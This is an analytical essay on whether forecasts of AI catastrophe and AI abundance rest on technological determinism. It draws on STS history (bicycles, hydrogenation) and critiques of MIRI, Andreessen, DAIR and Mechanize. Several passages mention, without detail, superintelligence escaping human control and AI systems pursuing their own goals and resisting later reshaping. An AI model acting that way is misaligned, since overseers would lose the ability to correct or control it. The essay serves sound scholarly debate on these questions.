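# Whether arguments for AI catastrophe and AI utopia share a determinist premise

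## What technological determinism claims

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, that it determines what happens to society, or both. Historians and philosophers argued about it for generations, mostly over mills, railways and factories, and artificial intelligence has revived the argument. Some people expect AI to destroy humanity, and others expect it to bring abundance. Critics say both groups wrongly treat the growth of AI capability as something that happens to society rather than something society does. Whether this criticism is fair depends largely on what each group is claiming, because "determinism" can refer to several claims.

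If no decision can change what AI systems will be able to do, or when, then governments can only adapt, such as by retraining workers, protecting power grids against new kinds of attack, or rewriting the tax code. If decisions can change it, governments and companies can also delay a system, license it, pay for a different kind, or refuse to build it. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how organisations describe AI's future, argues that stories of a predetermined path narrow the range of policies people consider. In its account, those who warn of extinction push for centralised control, accelerationists (who want AI development to go faster) reject regulation, and some critical scholars see reform as futile. It is odd for one premise to lead to such different conclusions. People who warn of extinction must believe that at least something about the path is open, because they would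 not ask for central control of a process they thought was beyond control.

Four terms come up throughout the debate. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at those tasks. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Compute is the computing power developers use to train and run AI systems.

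### Two claims under one name

Definitions of technological determinism differ in scope. *Acting Upon Us* (Tudge and Schmitt, 2026) defines it as the idea that technology alone shapes society and, by extension, history. This definition concerns the effects of technology once it exists. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of AI risk scenarios, describes a strong form in which technological development follows its own internal logic and dictates social change.

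Technological determinism combines two claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting the other. The development claim is that a capability will arrive in roughly a given form, at roughly a given time, whatever people decide. The effects claim is that once the capability exists, its main social result follows, whoever holds it and whatever rules apply. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable, but that taxes and ownership will decide who gains from it, accepts the development claim and rejects the effects claim. Someone who wants governments to ban superintelligence because it would kill everyone no matter who built it accepts the effects claim but rejects the development claim, since a ban would be pointless if superintelligence would arrive whatever people decided.

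In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) separated two questions raised by Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. He asked whether technologies have to come in that order, and how a mill could produce a feudal society.

Heilbroner thought technology develops in one main order. A society could not reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without electricity. He limited this claim to societies that want to develop such technology. Hero of Alexandria had a working steam device in antiquity, but it remained an expensive toy. Heilbroner also drew no timetable from the sequence, so even this well-known defence of determinism contains only the part of the development claim that concerns order.

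Heilbroner was even more cautious about technology's effects. The hand-mill needed craftsmen who could work at home and choose their own hours, while the steam-mill needed less skilled operatives who came to the factory and kept its timetable. Technology seemed to determine how work was organized, but not politics, since the Soviet Union had a technical base much like that of old-fashioned capitalism and called itself socialist. Heilbroner suggested that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He could not say whether the computer would bring the capitalist or the commissar, but he was sure it would bring the technician and the bureaucrat.

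According to Tudge and Schmitt, science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another, has conclusively rejected technological determinism. Many STS scholars hold instead that social groups construct both a technology and its impacts. The idea that technology *alone* shapes society is a very strong claim about technology's effects, and rejecting it leaves open whether a particular AI capability is close to certain to arrive.

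### Three strengths of assertion

Someone who says "AGI is coming and will transform society" may be making an unconditional claim that AGI will arrive and transform society whatever anyone does. They may instead be making a default claim, about what will happen unless people act to change it. Or they may be using loose shorthand for a conditional claim, that *if* somebody builds AGI, it will transform society, which leaves open whether anybody will.

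Writers rarely say whether they mean the unconditional or the default version, so readers have to infer it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) gives the unconditional reading to a 2024 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman begins the story of AI with people learning to melt sand and turn it into computer chips, and the paper argues that this starting point makes AI look like a natural unfolding and hides a series of choices. That seems right about the essay's tone. But Altman also wrote that the path ahead is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and because people can withhold their will, the essay supports a default reading too.

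*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) draws a related distinction between "strong" and "weak" camps among those who expect AI to transform society. Its example of the strong view is the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who by 1993 had named three mechanisms he thought sufficient to make a radical transformation inevitable: accelerating progress, an "intelligence explosion" set off by superintelligent machines, and the human desire for competitive advantage. Its example of the weak view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2009 called such a future likely if current technological trends continue and superintelligence turns out to be feasible.

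This sorts people by confidence rather than by how much room they leave for choice. Someone who says "There is a 70% chance of AGI by 2040, no matter what governments do" is uncertain about the outcome but gives governments no influence over the odds. Bostrom's two conditions also differ in how much they depend on choice. Whether superintelligence is feasible is a fact about nature that legislation cannot change, whereas trends continue partly because people keep funding them.

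Conditional claims are the most disputed of the three. The essay *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* defines determinism as "if x, then y", and counts the prediction that social media will destroy democracy as just as deterministic as the hope that it will connect the world. This definition is too broad. It covers every conditional claim about AGI, but also an engineer's warning that a reactor's fuel will melt if the reactor loses all cooling, which nobody objects to. A conditional claim about social media is suspect because the result depends on laws, business models and users' habits, which the speaker has left out. Whether a conditional claim about AGI has the same fault has to be argued case by case. Either way, the argument is about AGI's effects, since the claim leaves open whether anyone will build it.

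Conditional claims can also be about a technology's form, and some of these are very well supported. A set of New York University lecture slides, *Technological Determinism*, works through the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti's account of Edison's electric lighting system of 1877–82. Edison wanted to imitate gas lighting, which meant a central station and lamps that customers could switch on and off one by one. From there the reasoning runs:

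1. Lamps in a series circuit all go on and off together, so Edison had to wire them in parallel. In a parallel circuit the supply line carries the sum of the currents through all the lamps.
2. A lamp's power is voltage times current (P = VI). A low-resistance lamp gets its power from a low voltage and a large current, so many such lamps put a very large current through the line.
3. The line loses power as heat, equal to the square of the current times the line's own resistance (I²R). Ten times the current means a hundred times the loss.
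4. Edison could have offset this with lines of very low resistance, but they cost too much. That left small currents at a high voltage, and by Ohm's law (R = V/I) this requires a lamp of high resistance.

Vincenti concluded that once Edison had chosen to compete with gas lighting, he had little choice in important respects about how to do it. Vincenti still denied that this was technological determinism in any simple sense, because cost and physical laws such as Ohm's law limited what Edison could do but did not make him choose that goal.

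### A test for autonomy

The capability trajectory is the path over time of what AI systems can do. To ask whether it is beyond choice is to ask how much it would differ if people chose differently, and that can be put as a comparison of probabilities. The trajectory is autonomous of social choice to the extent that

P(capability by date *t* | policy A) ≈ P(capability by date *t* | policy B)

for every feasible pair of policies A and B. The upright bar means "given", and "policy" covers what companies, funders and researchers do as well as what governments do. If two policies that people could really adopt lead to very different probabilities, the trajectory depends on choice, and the size of the gap shows how much.

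A capability is inevitable only if its probability is close to one under every policy. Nearly equal probabilities are not enough, because they could all be low. A perpetual motion machine, for example, has a probability of zero under every policy because it would violate the laws of thermodynamics, so its absence is autonomous of choice in the sense of the test.

The answer also depends on the question. Suppose policy A lets companies train whatever they like, and policy B requires a government licence for the largest training runs. The figures below are invented to show the pattern.

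| Question | Example | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether | AGI exists by 2080 | 97% | 94% |
| When | AGI exists by 2032 | 75% | 30% |
| In what form | The first AGI acts on its own for long periods | 90% | 55% |
| In whose hands | A government controls the first AGI | 10% | 60% |

It is right to call AGI practically inevitable based on the top row, and also right to say, based on the other three, that nearly everything about it is up to us. Heilbroner's view is similarly mixed, since he holds that technologies appear in a fixed order but not at fixed dates.

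The effects claim requires a separate comparison, between P(outcome | capability, policy A) and P(outcome | capability, policy B). The capability exists in both cases, and only the rules and the people in charge differ.

The test's weakness is that its result depends on which policies count as feasible. If every international agreement is excluded as unrealistic, the remaining policies may differ so little that the trajectory looks autonomous, whereas including a worldwide halt makes many outcomes look possible. Two people who agree about how AI research works can therefore disagree about autonomy because they disagree about politics. It is also impossible to run the same decade twice under different policies, so estimates have to come from indirect evidence, such as how earlier inventions arose and what happened when governments tried to restrict them.

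### Predicted choices and collective choices

Critics and defenders of AI forecasts often confuse predicting what people will choose with saying that they have no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes causal determinism from fatalism and predictability. Causal determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything afterwards. Fatalism is the view that certain events will happen no matter what we do. People can predict some things in a world that is not deterministic, and can fail to predict things in one that is. The unconditional development claim resembles fatalism more than causal determinism, because "whatever people decide" implies that decisions don't affect the outcome, while in a causally deterministic world they are still among the causes of what happens.

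A high forecast does not have to be fatalist. The overall probability of a capability is an average over policies, weighted by how likely people are to adopt each one:

P(capability) = P(capability | A) × P(A) + P(capability | B) × P(B)

Suppose a capability has a 90% chance of arriving under policy A and a 10% chance under policy B, and people are 95% likely to adopt A. The forecast is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. A critic may think the forecaster is denying that choice matters, even though in the forecaster's own figures the choice of policy changes the probability by 80 percentage points. Defenders make the reverse mistake when they conclude from the fact that companies are very eager to build AI that nothing could stop them.

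The way people write about the future can also obscure predicted choices. *Why do we need social singularity?* treats determinism partly as a habit of scenario-building that favours technical momentum. A scenario writer may believe firmly in human choice but still describe each new model in detail and leave laws and institutions in the background, which will give readers a determinist picture.

The other confusion is between each actor being free and the group being able to change course. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten prisoners who are each free to walk out, but the first to leave locks in the other nine, so they cannot all go. With AI, a group can also be able to stop something that no single member could. Suppose five companies each have an independent 50% chance of building some system by a given date. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, about 97%. If one company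 quits, the chance falls only to about 94%, and the drop is smaller if its staff join the other four. If all five quit, the chance falls to zero.

So each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would barely matter, even though the five together decide the whole outcome. Under the autonomy test, the trajectory hardly responds to one company's choices but depends completely on the choices of all five acting together. Neither figure shows whether five rivals can act together, which depends on trust and enforcement.

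### Bimber's three senses, and hard and soft versions

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, writing in the 1990s, found that scholars used "technological determinism" in three senses.

- **Nomological** determinism (from the Greek for "law") holds that, given the laws of nature and the technology a society already has, only one future course is possible. Marx's mills, read literally, are the standard example.
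- **Normative** determinism holds that technology comes to dominate when a society values efficiency and productivity so highly that it stops asking ethical or political questions about its machines. The cause lies in what people value, and in principle they could change their minds.
- The **unintended consequences** sense holds that people cannot foresee what their inventions will do, even when they choose carefully. The makers of the first cars wanted something faster than a horse, and polluted air came with it.

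Bimber argued that only the nomological sense counts as technological determinism. In the normative account, the driving force is culture. Unintended consequences show that people lack foresight, and laws and wars have unintended consequences too. The distinction matters for AI because a warning that developers will lose control of a system they do not understand is, on its face, a claim about unintended consequences. Such a warning can be true even if the developers were entirely free not to build the system.

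Scholars also distinguish hard determinism, in which choice makes no lasting difference, from soft determinism, in which technology and competition push strongly in one direction but choice still affects timing, form or outcome. Heilbroner took the phrase "soft determinism" from the philosopher William James, who had used it scornfully of philosophers who thought every act necessary and still called people free. Heilbroner recommended it for thinking about how machines affect social relations, partly because engineers design machines around the education and wages of the available workers. Later scholars often attribute the pressure to competition between states or firms, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe does.

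A hard determinist can concede that a treaty might delay superintelligence by ten years, but reply that the delay would make no lasting difference. That reply works only if superintelligence would have the same effects whenever it arrived. If researchers used the ten years to solve alignment, the treaty would have changed the outcome as well as the date.

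## The critics' case that fear and hope about AI share one assumption

Critics were saying that optimists and pessimists about technology make the same mistake before the current argument about AI began. *The social shaping of technology* (1999), a reader edited by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman, challenges the idea that people may welcome technological change or protest about it but cannot fundamentally alter it. Critics now say that hopeful and fearful forecasts about AI both rest on this idea. In their view, both sides argue over how to feel about something that is coming, and neither asks who is making it or whether those people could make something else.

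The charge draws on decades of historical work in science and technology studies (STS), most of it on machines much simpler than AI. The best-known example is the bicycle.

### How the bicycle got its shape

The traditional history of the bicycle runs in a line from the boneshaker, through the high-wheeled penny-farthing, to the "safety" bicycle with its low wheels and rear chain drive. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, argued that this development looks linear only in hindsight. In the 1880s cyclists could choose among several modified high-wheelers, which people at the time saw as serious rivals. Lawson's Bicyclette, a low machine with a rear chain drive that now looks like an ancestor of the modern bicycle, failed commercially.

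Pinch and Bijker treated the bicycle's development as repeated variation and selection, and asked why some variants survived and others died out. They worked in four steps:

1. They identified the relevant social groups. A group, in their sense, is a set of people who attach the same meaning to an object. For the penny-farthing these included the young men "of means and nerve" who rode it for sport, women, and anti-cyclists, who threw stones at riders and thrust sticks into their wheels.
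2. They asked what problems each group had with the machine, on the principle that nothing is a problem until some group regards it as one. The answers reveal interpretive flexibility, which means that one object can be several things at once. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* contrasts the "Unsafe machine", which caught women's skirts and threw them off, with the "Macho machine", on which young men showed off.
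3. They listed the available solutions, including some that had nothing to do with engineering. A change in attitudes towards women wearing trousers would have helped women to ride, just as a lower wheel would.
4. They looked for closure, the point at which the groups stop arguing because they see the problem as solved. It need not actually be solved. One advertisement promised "almost absolute safety" on the Facile, a modified high-wheeler, although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous.

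The air tyre reached closure in a different way. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, but most engineers thought it a monstrosity, the public found it ugly and funny, and sporting cyclists did not think vibration was a problem. When air tyres first appeared on a racing bicycle, the crowd laughed, but the bicycle outpaced all its rivals. The tyre was then accepted as the solution to a different problem, how to go faster, which mattered to people who had never wanted a cure for vibration.

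On this account, the safety bicycle took shape gradually from 1879 to 1898, rather than being invented in 1884, the usual date. By 1898 everyone took its diamond frame, rear chain drive and air tyres for granted.

The study is good evidence that a technology's form depends on which groups get to decide what counts as a problem, but weaker evidence against determinism in general. Social groups decided that speed mattered, but not which tyre was faster. Pinch and Bijker insist that the successful designs were "not the only possible ones", but one history with one outcome cannot show that. The diamond frame is still the standard more than a century later, in countries with very different customs, and a determinist could argue that it would have won out whatever rival designs came first. The study is also little help in judging *whether* somebody would have built a practical two-wheeler, which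 is closer to what people ask about AGI.

### Social shaping

MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in the *Introductory essay* to their reader, separate technological determinism into a theory of society and a theory of technology. These correspond closely to the effects claim and the development claim, respectively.

MacKenzie and Wajcman think determinism is partly right as a theory of society. Their example is the historian Lynn White's argument that the stirrup led to feudalism. Stirrups let a mounted warrior strike hard without falling off. White argued that fighting this way was so effective, and so expensive, that society reorganised to give land to an elite of horsemen. But the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest, so other conditions must have mattered, such as the decline of trade, which left land as the only reliable source of wealth. MacKenzie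 and Wajcman conclude that technology has social effects but never produces them alone.

The critics reject the determinist theory of technology outright. In their view, the belief that technology "just changes" makes people passive, because they ask how to adapt to technology instead of how to shape it, and decisions that belong in politics are no longer made there.

Their best evidence comes from the chemical industry. The German firm I. G. Farben and its predecessors used hydrogenation, which combines substances with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure, to make ammonia, then wood alcohol, then gasoline from coal. The historian Thomas Hughes found that social pressures influenced every step, above all the German state's wish to do without foreign raw materials in wartime, even though the sequence looks like one technique unfolding by its own logic. The American company Du Pont took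 up the processes for ammonia and wood alcohol but did not find gasoline a natural next step. This case is more persuasive than the bicycle because it compares two companies that started down the same path in different countries.

In the essay, MacKenzie and Wajcman also concede a good deal to determinists. They accept that market competition makes technical change inevitable, because firms must keep innovating to compete. They still call the process social, because societies organise economic life differently. Soviet planners set prices and rewarded managers for meeting short-term output targets, so managers had reason to avoid large changes. A reform in 1965 tied rewards more closely to profit, but planners still set the prices, so the best profits came from old products that had become cheap to make, and innovation slowed.

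MacKenzie and Wajcman warn against taking "socially shaped" to mean "under somebody's control". Several groups shaped personal computing, including hobbyists who wanted a machine to play with and members of the 1960s and 1970s counterculture who hoped to free computing from the military and big corporations, but none of them determined the result. A process can therefore be entirely social without anyone being able to steer it. Critics who show that people are making AI have not yet shown that those people, or their governments, could make it turn out differently.

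### Winner's objection

In the 1985 first edition of their reader, MacKenzie and Wajcman complained that social scientists concentrated on technology's effects and left a prior question open (Pittinsky, 2019, *The Social Shaping of Technology (SST)*). Eight years later, the political theorist Langdon Winner complained that the scholars who had taken up that question neglected technology's effects.

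In *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993), Winner objected that social constructivists explain why one design beat another and then stop. They rarely ask what the winning design did to people's sense of themselves, their communities or their daily lives. He also attacked the idea of relevant social groups, because a researcher who follows the people arguing over a design will miss those who had no voice in it but must live with the result.

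Pinch and Bijker can partly answer this, since they included women and even the stone-throwers. But their method counts a group as relevant only if its members attach a meaning to the object, and historians can find such a group only if it left some trace. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, a reply to Winner, grants that most constructivists have not focused on evaluating consequences. Other scholars have tried to repair the approach. *The Social Construction of Technology*, for instance, uses concepts from organizational sociology and political economy to account for the influence of social structure.

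Winner's objection matters for AI because warnings of catastrophe are about consequences, and about people who had no say in the design. A critic who dismisses such warnings merely because they predict effects repeats the neglect Winner complained of. Winner also made conditional predictions about effects. MacKenzie and Wajcman report Winner's argument that a society which bases its energy supply on plutonium may come under pressure to watch its citizens more closely, to prevent theft. They note that the recycling of nuclear fuel had not led to restrictions on civil liberties, but they defend the form of the argument. "If anyone builds superintelligence, humans will lose control" has a similar form, though it is stated with far more confidence. STS gives no general reason to reject this claim, but the absence of those restrictions in Winner's example is a reason to be wary of that confidence.

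### Three versions of the charge against AI forecasts

Critics of AI forecasts agree that hope and fear share an assumption but disagree about what it is. One version is that AGI will arrive. Müller and Spielkamp discuss it in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems. In their account, somebody speculates that AGI may exist one day, and others begin to treat its arrival as given. That assumption then constrains every other policy decision, when AGI should, they argue, be one of the outcomes that policy can promote or avoid. The public ends up asking how to align a superintelligence that is on its way instead of what kinds of AI it wants, who should develop them and under what limits.

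Müller and Spielkamp find this pattern on both sides. Hopeful writers suggest that AI will help to deliver fusion power and that environmental problems will then resolve themselves. Fearful writers say the risk of extinction matters far more than any other problem. These views attract money, including $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, directed to AI safety research focused on alignment.

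This is a plausible account of how a debate can narrow, but the quotations meant to show determinism are less convincing. Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI is a claim about engineering knowledge. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write that business can go on as usual only if current trends in AI "effectively grind to a halt", which is a claim about what happens by default if the trends continue. For a pessimistic example, the paper cites a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice among those who fear extinction. He demands in its title that "we" shut AI development down, which a fatalist would be unlikely to do.

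Müller and Spielkamp's next criticism also fits poorly with the first. They object that some philosophers multiply even a 1% chance of disaster by a vast number of future people, so that the result outweighs every present concern. That arithmetic may well be flawed, but a person who reasons this way does not need AGI to be inevitable, because a small chance is enough. Their complaint about misplaced attention does not depend on the charge of determinism.

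Fisher and Severini also look for the shared belief in expectations about AGI, but they trace its history. They group writers by whether they expect AGI to transform society, regardless of whether they think it would be good or bad. This puts hopeful and fearful writers in one camp, which Fisher and Severini call "transformationalists". The opposing "skeptics" doubt that AI can meet such high expectations.

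Fisher and Severini trace the transformationalist outlook to the movement that formed in the 1980s and 1990s around the Singularity, a point at which accelerating progress changes human life beyond recognition. The idea goes back at least to 1904, when the historian Henry Adams drew a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction. He later predicted that progress would shoot up towards infinity by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 Vernor Vinge called the Singularity inevitable. He admitted that nobody could yet predict the technical process behind it, but said the process was not important. His position is an almost pure form of the development claim. Ray Kurzweil later extended the acceleration of computing into a law covering the whole history of the universe.

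Their case against Nick Bostrom is more indirect. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) rejects Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relies on surveys of experts for its dates. Fisher and Severini reply that many of those experts had probably absorbed Singularity thinking, so the dates still reflect it. The more recent survey had a response rate of 31%, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran. These are good reasons to distrust the dates, but they are not evidence that Bostrom or the respondents thought decisions made no difference, because an expert who answers "2040" may expect companies to keep choosing to build AI.

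The label "transformationalist" also covers two beliefs. Fisher and Severini say that transformationalists think *continued* AI development will inevitably have a profound effect on society. This conditional claim about effects leaves open whether development will continue. They also say that transformationalists treat AGI as "an eventuality", which is a claim that it will be developed. Many people who fear AI accept the conditional claim and campaign to prevent AGI.

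Skeptics can be determinists too. Theodore Modis, whom Fisher and Severini count among the skeptics, holds that growth of every kind follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to internet adoption and expected it to stop at about 72%, but American use is now around 92%. Governments would have no more influence over progress if a natural law made it level off than if one made it accelerate.

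The remaining version of the charge is about what AI is. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with electricity or the internet, which transformed society while people and institutions stayed in charge. They reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI will be an agent in determining its own future. They expect the largest social effects to take decades, because putting a capability to use takes longer than inventing it.

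Narayanan and Kapoor make a different accusation from Müller and Spielkamp. They dispute the effects claim, particularly the idea that humans would lose control. The history of bicycles and synthetic fuel offers limited guidance on that question, because neither air tyres nor I. G. Farben's hydrogenation plants had goals or could resist a change of policy. If AI systems remain tools like these, the usual lessons of science and technology studies (STS) apply to them. If some pursue goals of their own, people will have shaped them at the start but may not be able to reshape them later. Rejecting determinism doesn't settle which of these will happen.

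### Three manifestos compared

The most systematic attempt to show that opposing camps share a determinist premise is *The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev. They chose one text from each of three groups:

- *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen
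- the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which opposes harmful uses of AI and works with marginalised communities

They compared the texts on four dimensions: the desired future, the view of society and its values, the role of science and technology, and the room left for human agency. The texts differ widely on the first three. MIRI wants humanity to survive, Andreessen wants growth, and DAIR wants technology that is accountable to the people it affects. MIRI fears that AI will take over scientific discovery, Andreessen sees technology as a source of moral progress, and DAIR treats research as a political activity in which declining to build something can be the right choice.

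Oldenburg and Papyshev find that the three texts treat agency similarly. In their reading, each presents the future as predetermined unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. The table summarises their reading of each text.

| Text | What it expects | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligence disempowers or kills humanity | A coordinated international halt, or strict limits |
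| Andreessen | Markets and technology bring abundance | Regulation and pessimism, which lead to stagnation |
| DAIR | AI entrenches existing inequality | Community-led research and refusal to build harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that three texts are a small sample, calling their analysis a snapshot. The choice of texts is a bigger problem than the number. They deliberately picked manifesto-style documents, and people write manifestos to persuade readers that everything depends on acting now. Three manifestos about housing or farming might well show the same pattern. Oldenburg and Papyshev also don't report whether other readers would have classified the texts the same way, which matters because most of the finding rests on interpretation.

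The table's right-hand column creates a more basic difficulty. If an international halt would prevent the disaster, then the disaster is not predetermined. Oldenburg and Papyshev see this. They call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic" and also say that it leaves a narrow window for intervention. In the terms of the autonomy test, they read MIRI as saying that

P(catastrophe | no halt) ≈ 1, while P(catastrophe | enforced halt) is much lower.

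A gap that large between two policies means the technology is not autonomous. "Inevitable unless we act" is a claim about what happens if no one acts, and counting it as determinism makes the word cover almost any serious warning.

This evidence doesn't show that Andreessen is a determinist either. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that his manifesto explicitly rejects technological determinism. They call it determinist anyway because it treats free markets as the only way to prosperity and government intervention as an obstacle. But if governments can prevent prosperity, it isn't inevitable. Believing that only one policy works is narrow and possibly dogmatic, but it implies that the choice of policy matters a great deal.

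DAIR's supposed determinism differs from that of the other two camps. Oldenburg and Papyshev call it societal, meaning that funding, institutions and existing power will steer AI towards injustice unless people resist. These are social forces, close to what MacKenzie and Wajcman recommend looking for. The finding that all three camps are determinist therefore combines a claim about what machines would do with claims about markets and about power. It also applies to the critics of AI hype, who were supposed to be avoiding this mistake.

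By the same standard, AlgorithmWatch would be fatalist too. Müller and Spielkamp write that genuine dialogue "remains impossible" as long as the frameworks they criticise dominate. That is also a claim about what happens by default, and it seems unfair to call it fatalism.

Oldenburg and Papyshev stretch the concept of determinism further when they discuss governments. They find it in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and in a 2023 American executive order that used an amount of computation, 10²⁶ operations, as a trigger for regulation. But a government that sets a threshold is trying to influence what happens, so "determinist" here seems to mean little more than "too sure about where the risks lie". Either rule may still be crude, and risk may depend on context in ways that categories miss.

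The critics also cite stronger evidence, a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Because the study covers several governments and deals directly with claims of inevitability, it supports the critics' view that such language is common among powerful institutions. It does not show whether people who warn of extinction talk the same way.

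Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend "pragmatic" governance, in which officials record the harm AI systems actually do, test rules on a small scale and revise them. They consider the objection that some disasters might be visible only when it is too late, and answer that most AI failures so far have been observable and have allowed people to learn, as nuclear regulators did when they changed their rules after accidents. They leave open whether the comparison holds. Their practical disagreement with MIRI therefore depends on whether humanity could survive the first serious failure and learn from it, and the charge of determinism has no bearing on that.

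### What remains of the charge

The charge is strongest against unconditional claims, such as Vinge's 1983 statement. Altman's 2021 description of the coming future as "unstoppable", which Fisher and Severini quote, is another example if Altman meant it literally. Such claims treat capability as something that happens to society. But in the material these critics collect, they come mostly from people who welcomed the change or set out to predict it. The critics offer much less evidence that people who warn of catastrophe make unconditional claims about AI's arrival.

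The simple charge of determinism does not apply to default claims, but a narrower one may. Suppose a writer gives catastrophe a 95% chance with no regulation, 94% with licences and safety tests, 93% with public ownership of AI companies, and 10% with a worldwide halt. (The figures are invented.) This writer believes that choice matters, because a halt would greatly reduce the risk, but also that the policies legislatures normally consider would make almost no difference. Critics can reasonably ask why those policies would matter so little, and can cite STS cases such as hydrogenation, in which the state's aims and the structure of the industry affected what engineers built.

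A reader who thinks a worldwide halt is politically impossible is left with figures from 93% to 95%, so the writer's call to action reads like a prophecy. This may explain why careful readers find fatalism in texts that demand intervention.

When a claim is conditional, critics have to look at what the speaker has left out. "If a company builds superintelligence, it will bring abundance" leaves out who owns the system and who receives the gains. "If a company builds superintelligence, everyone will die" leaves out much less if the reason is that nobody could control the system, because ownership and tax law would then matter little. The two claims need different evidence, and a critic cannot refute both by pointing out that society shapes technology.

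The critics also reasonably object to treating AGI as what happens when nobody decides anything. Investors have to decide to pay for the next data centre, engineers to work there, and governments to approve its power supply. Saying that AGI will arrive "unless we act" can hide these decisions, because it counts only the people who would stop AI development as acting.

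## Optimists who say the path is fixed, and optimists who do not

The three founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up, welcome AI and claim more bluntly than most of its supporters that nobody can stop it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than a ship's captain choosing a course. People can put up barriers, they argue, but these "only delay the inevitable" replacement of human labour by machines.

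Mechanize's founders have a stake in this argument, which is a reason to check it closely but not to dismiss it. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, reports that they came from Epoch AI, an institute that measures what AI models can do, and that Mechanize's stated mission is to automate every job. The company builds practice tasks on which AI systems learn to write software, and the essay ends with an invitation to apply for engineering jobs.

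### The Mechanize argument

The argument has six steps, marked here by the kind of claim each one makes:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and people usually make it soon after it becomes possible. Humanity discovers this order and does not choose it. (*Development claim*)
2. Societies cannot forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages and has no good substitute. (*Development claim*)
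3. AI that replaces workers entirely would offer such advantages, and would eventually be far more competitive than AI that only assists them. (*Effects claim*)
4. Somebody will therefore build it, and employers will use it for virtually every job. (*Development claim about the building, effects claim about the jobs*)
5. The benefits of full automation will probably far exceed the costs. (*Effects claim and value judgement*)
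6. People should therefore hasten it. (*Value judgement*)

Barnett and colleagues cite, as evidence for the fixed order, inventions that several people made independently and the many things that Aztec and Spanish societies had in common when they met. They also estimate from the chip-maker Nvidia's revenue that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The gap is short, but the example takes the supply of chips as given.

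Even if technologies can only be invented in a fixed order, that doesn't make any of them inevitable. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could invent the telescope, but not everyone who can grind lenses must build one. Barnett and colleagues' argument depends mostly on the claim that societies cannot forgo a technology with large and unique advantages. They contrast nuclear power, which countries can restrict because coal and gas do the same job, with nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. They also cite failed attempts to control printing, industrial machinery and encryption, and they set human cloning aside because any competitive advantage from it would take decades or longer to appear.

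Barnett and colleagues describe the future as fixed by "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives". This is a prediction about what people will choose, because tax, liability and patent law all help determine what is profitable. Calling the incentives "unavoidable" assumes that no feasible law could change them enough to alter the outcome, which is most of what they need to prove.

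Barnett and colleagues base their case for replacing workers rather than assisting them on an example about cleaning. A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm helps a person clean a room, but the person still has to be there. With fully autonomous robots, a company could clean a thousand rooms at once and employ nobody. The human worker is a bottleneck, and they think the same is true of virtually every job. This reasoning is strong where customers care only about the result, but weaker where they want a person, as some patients, parents and defendants may, because a machine is then not a full substitute however capable it is.

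### What "inevitable" leaves open

Near the start of the essay, Barnett and colleagues write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". Later they allow that delaying a transformative technology or regulating its use may be possible, and deny only that societies can forgo it entirely. In the terms of the autonomy test, they hold that

P(full automation eventually | attempted ban) ≈ P(full automation eventually | no ban) ≈ 1,

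but they can accept that a ban would lower the probability of full automation by 2040. They also leave open who builds it, since they say the only real choice is whether to hasten the change ourselves or wait for others to start it. So they treat *whether* as fixed, and *when* and *in whose hands* as at least partly open.

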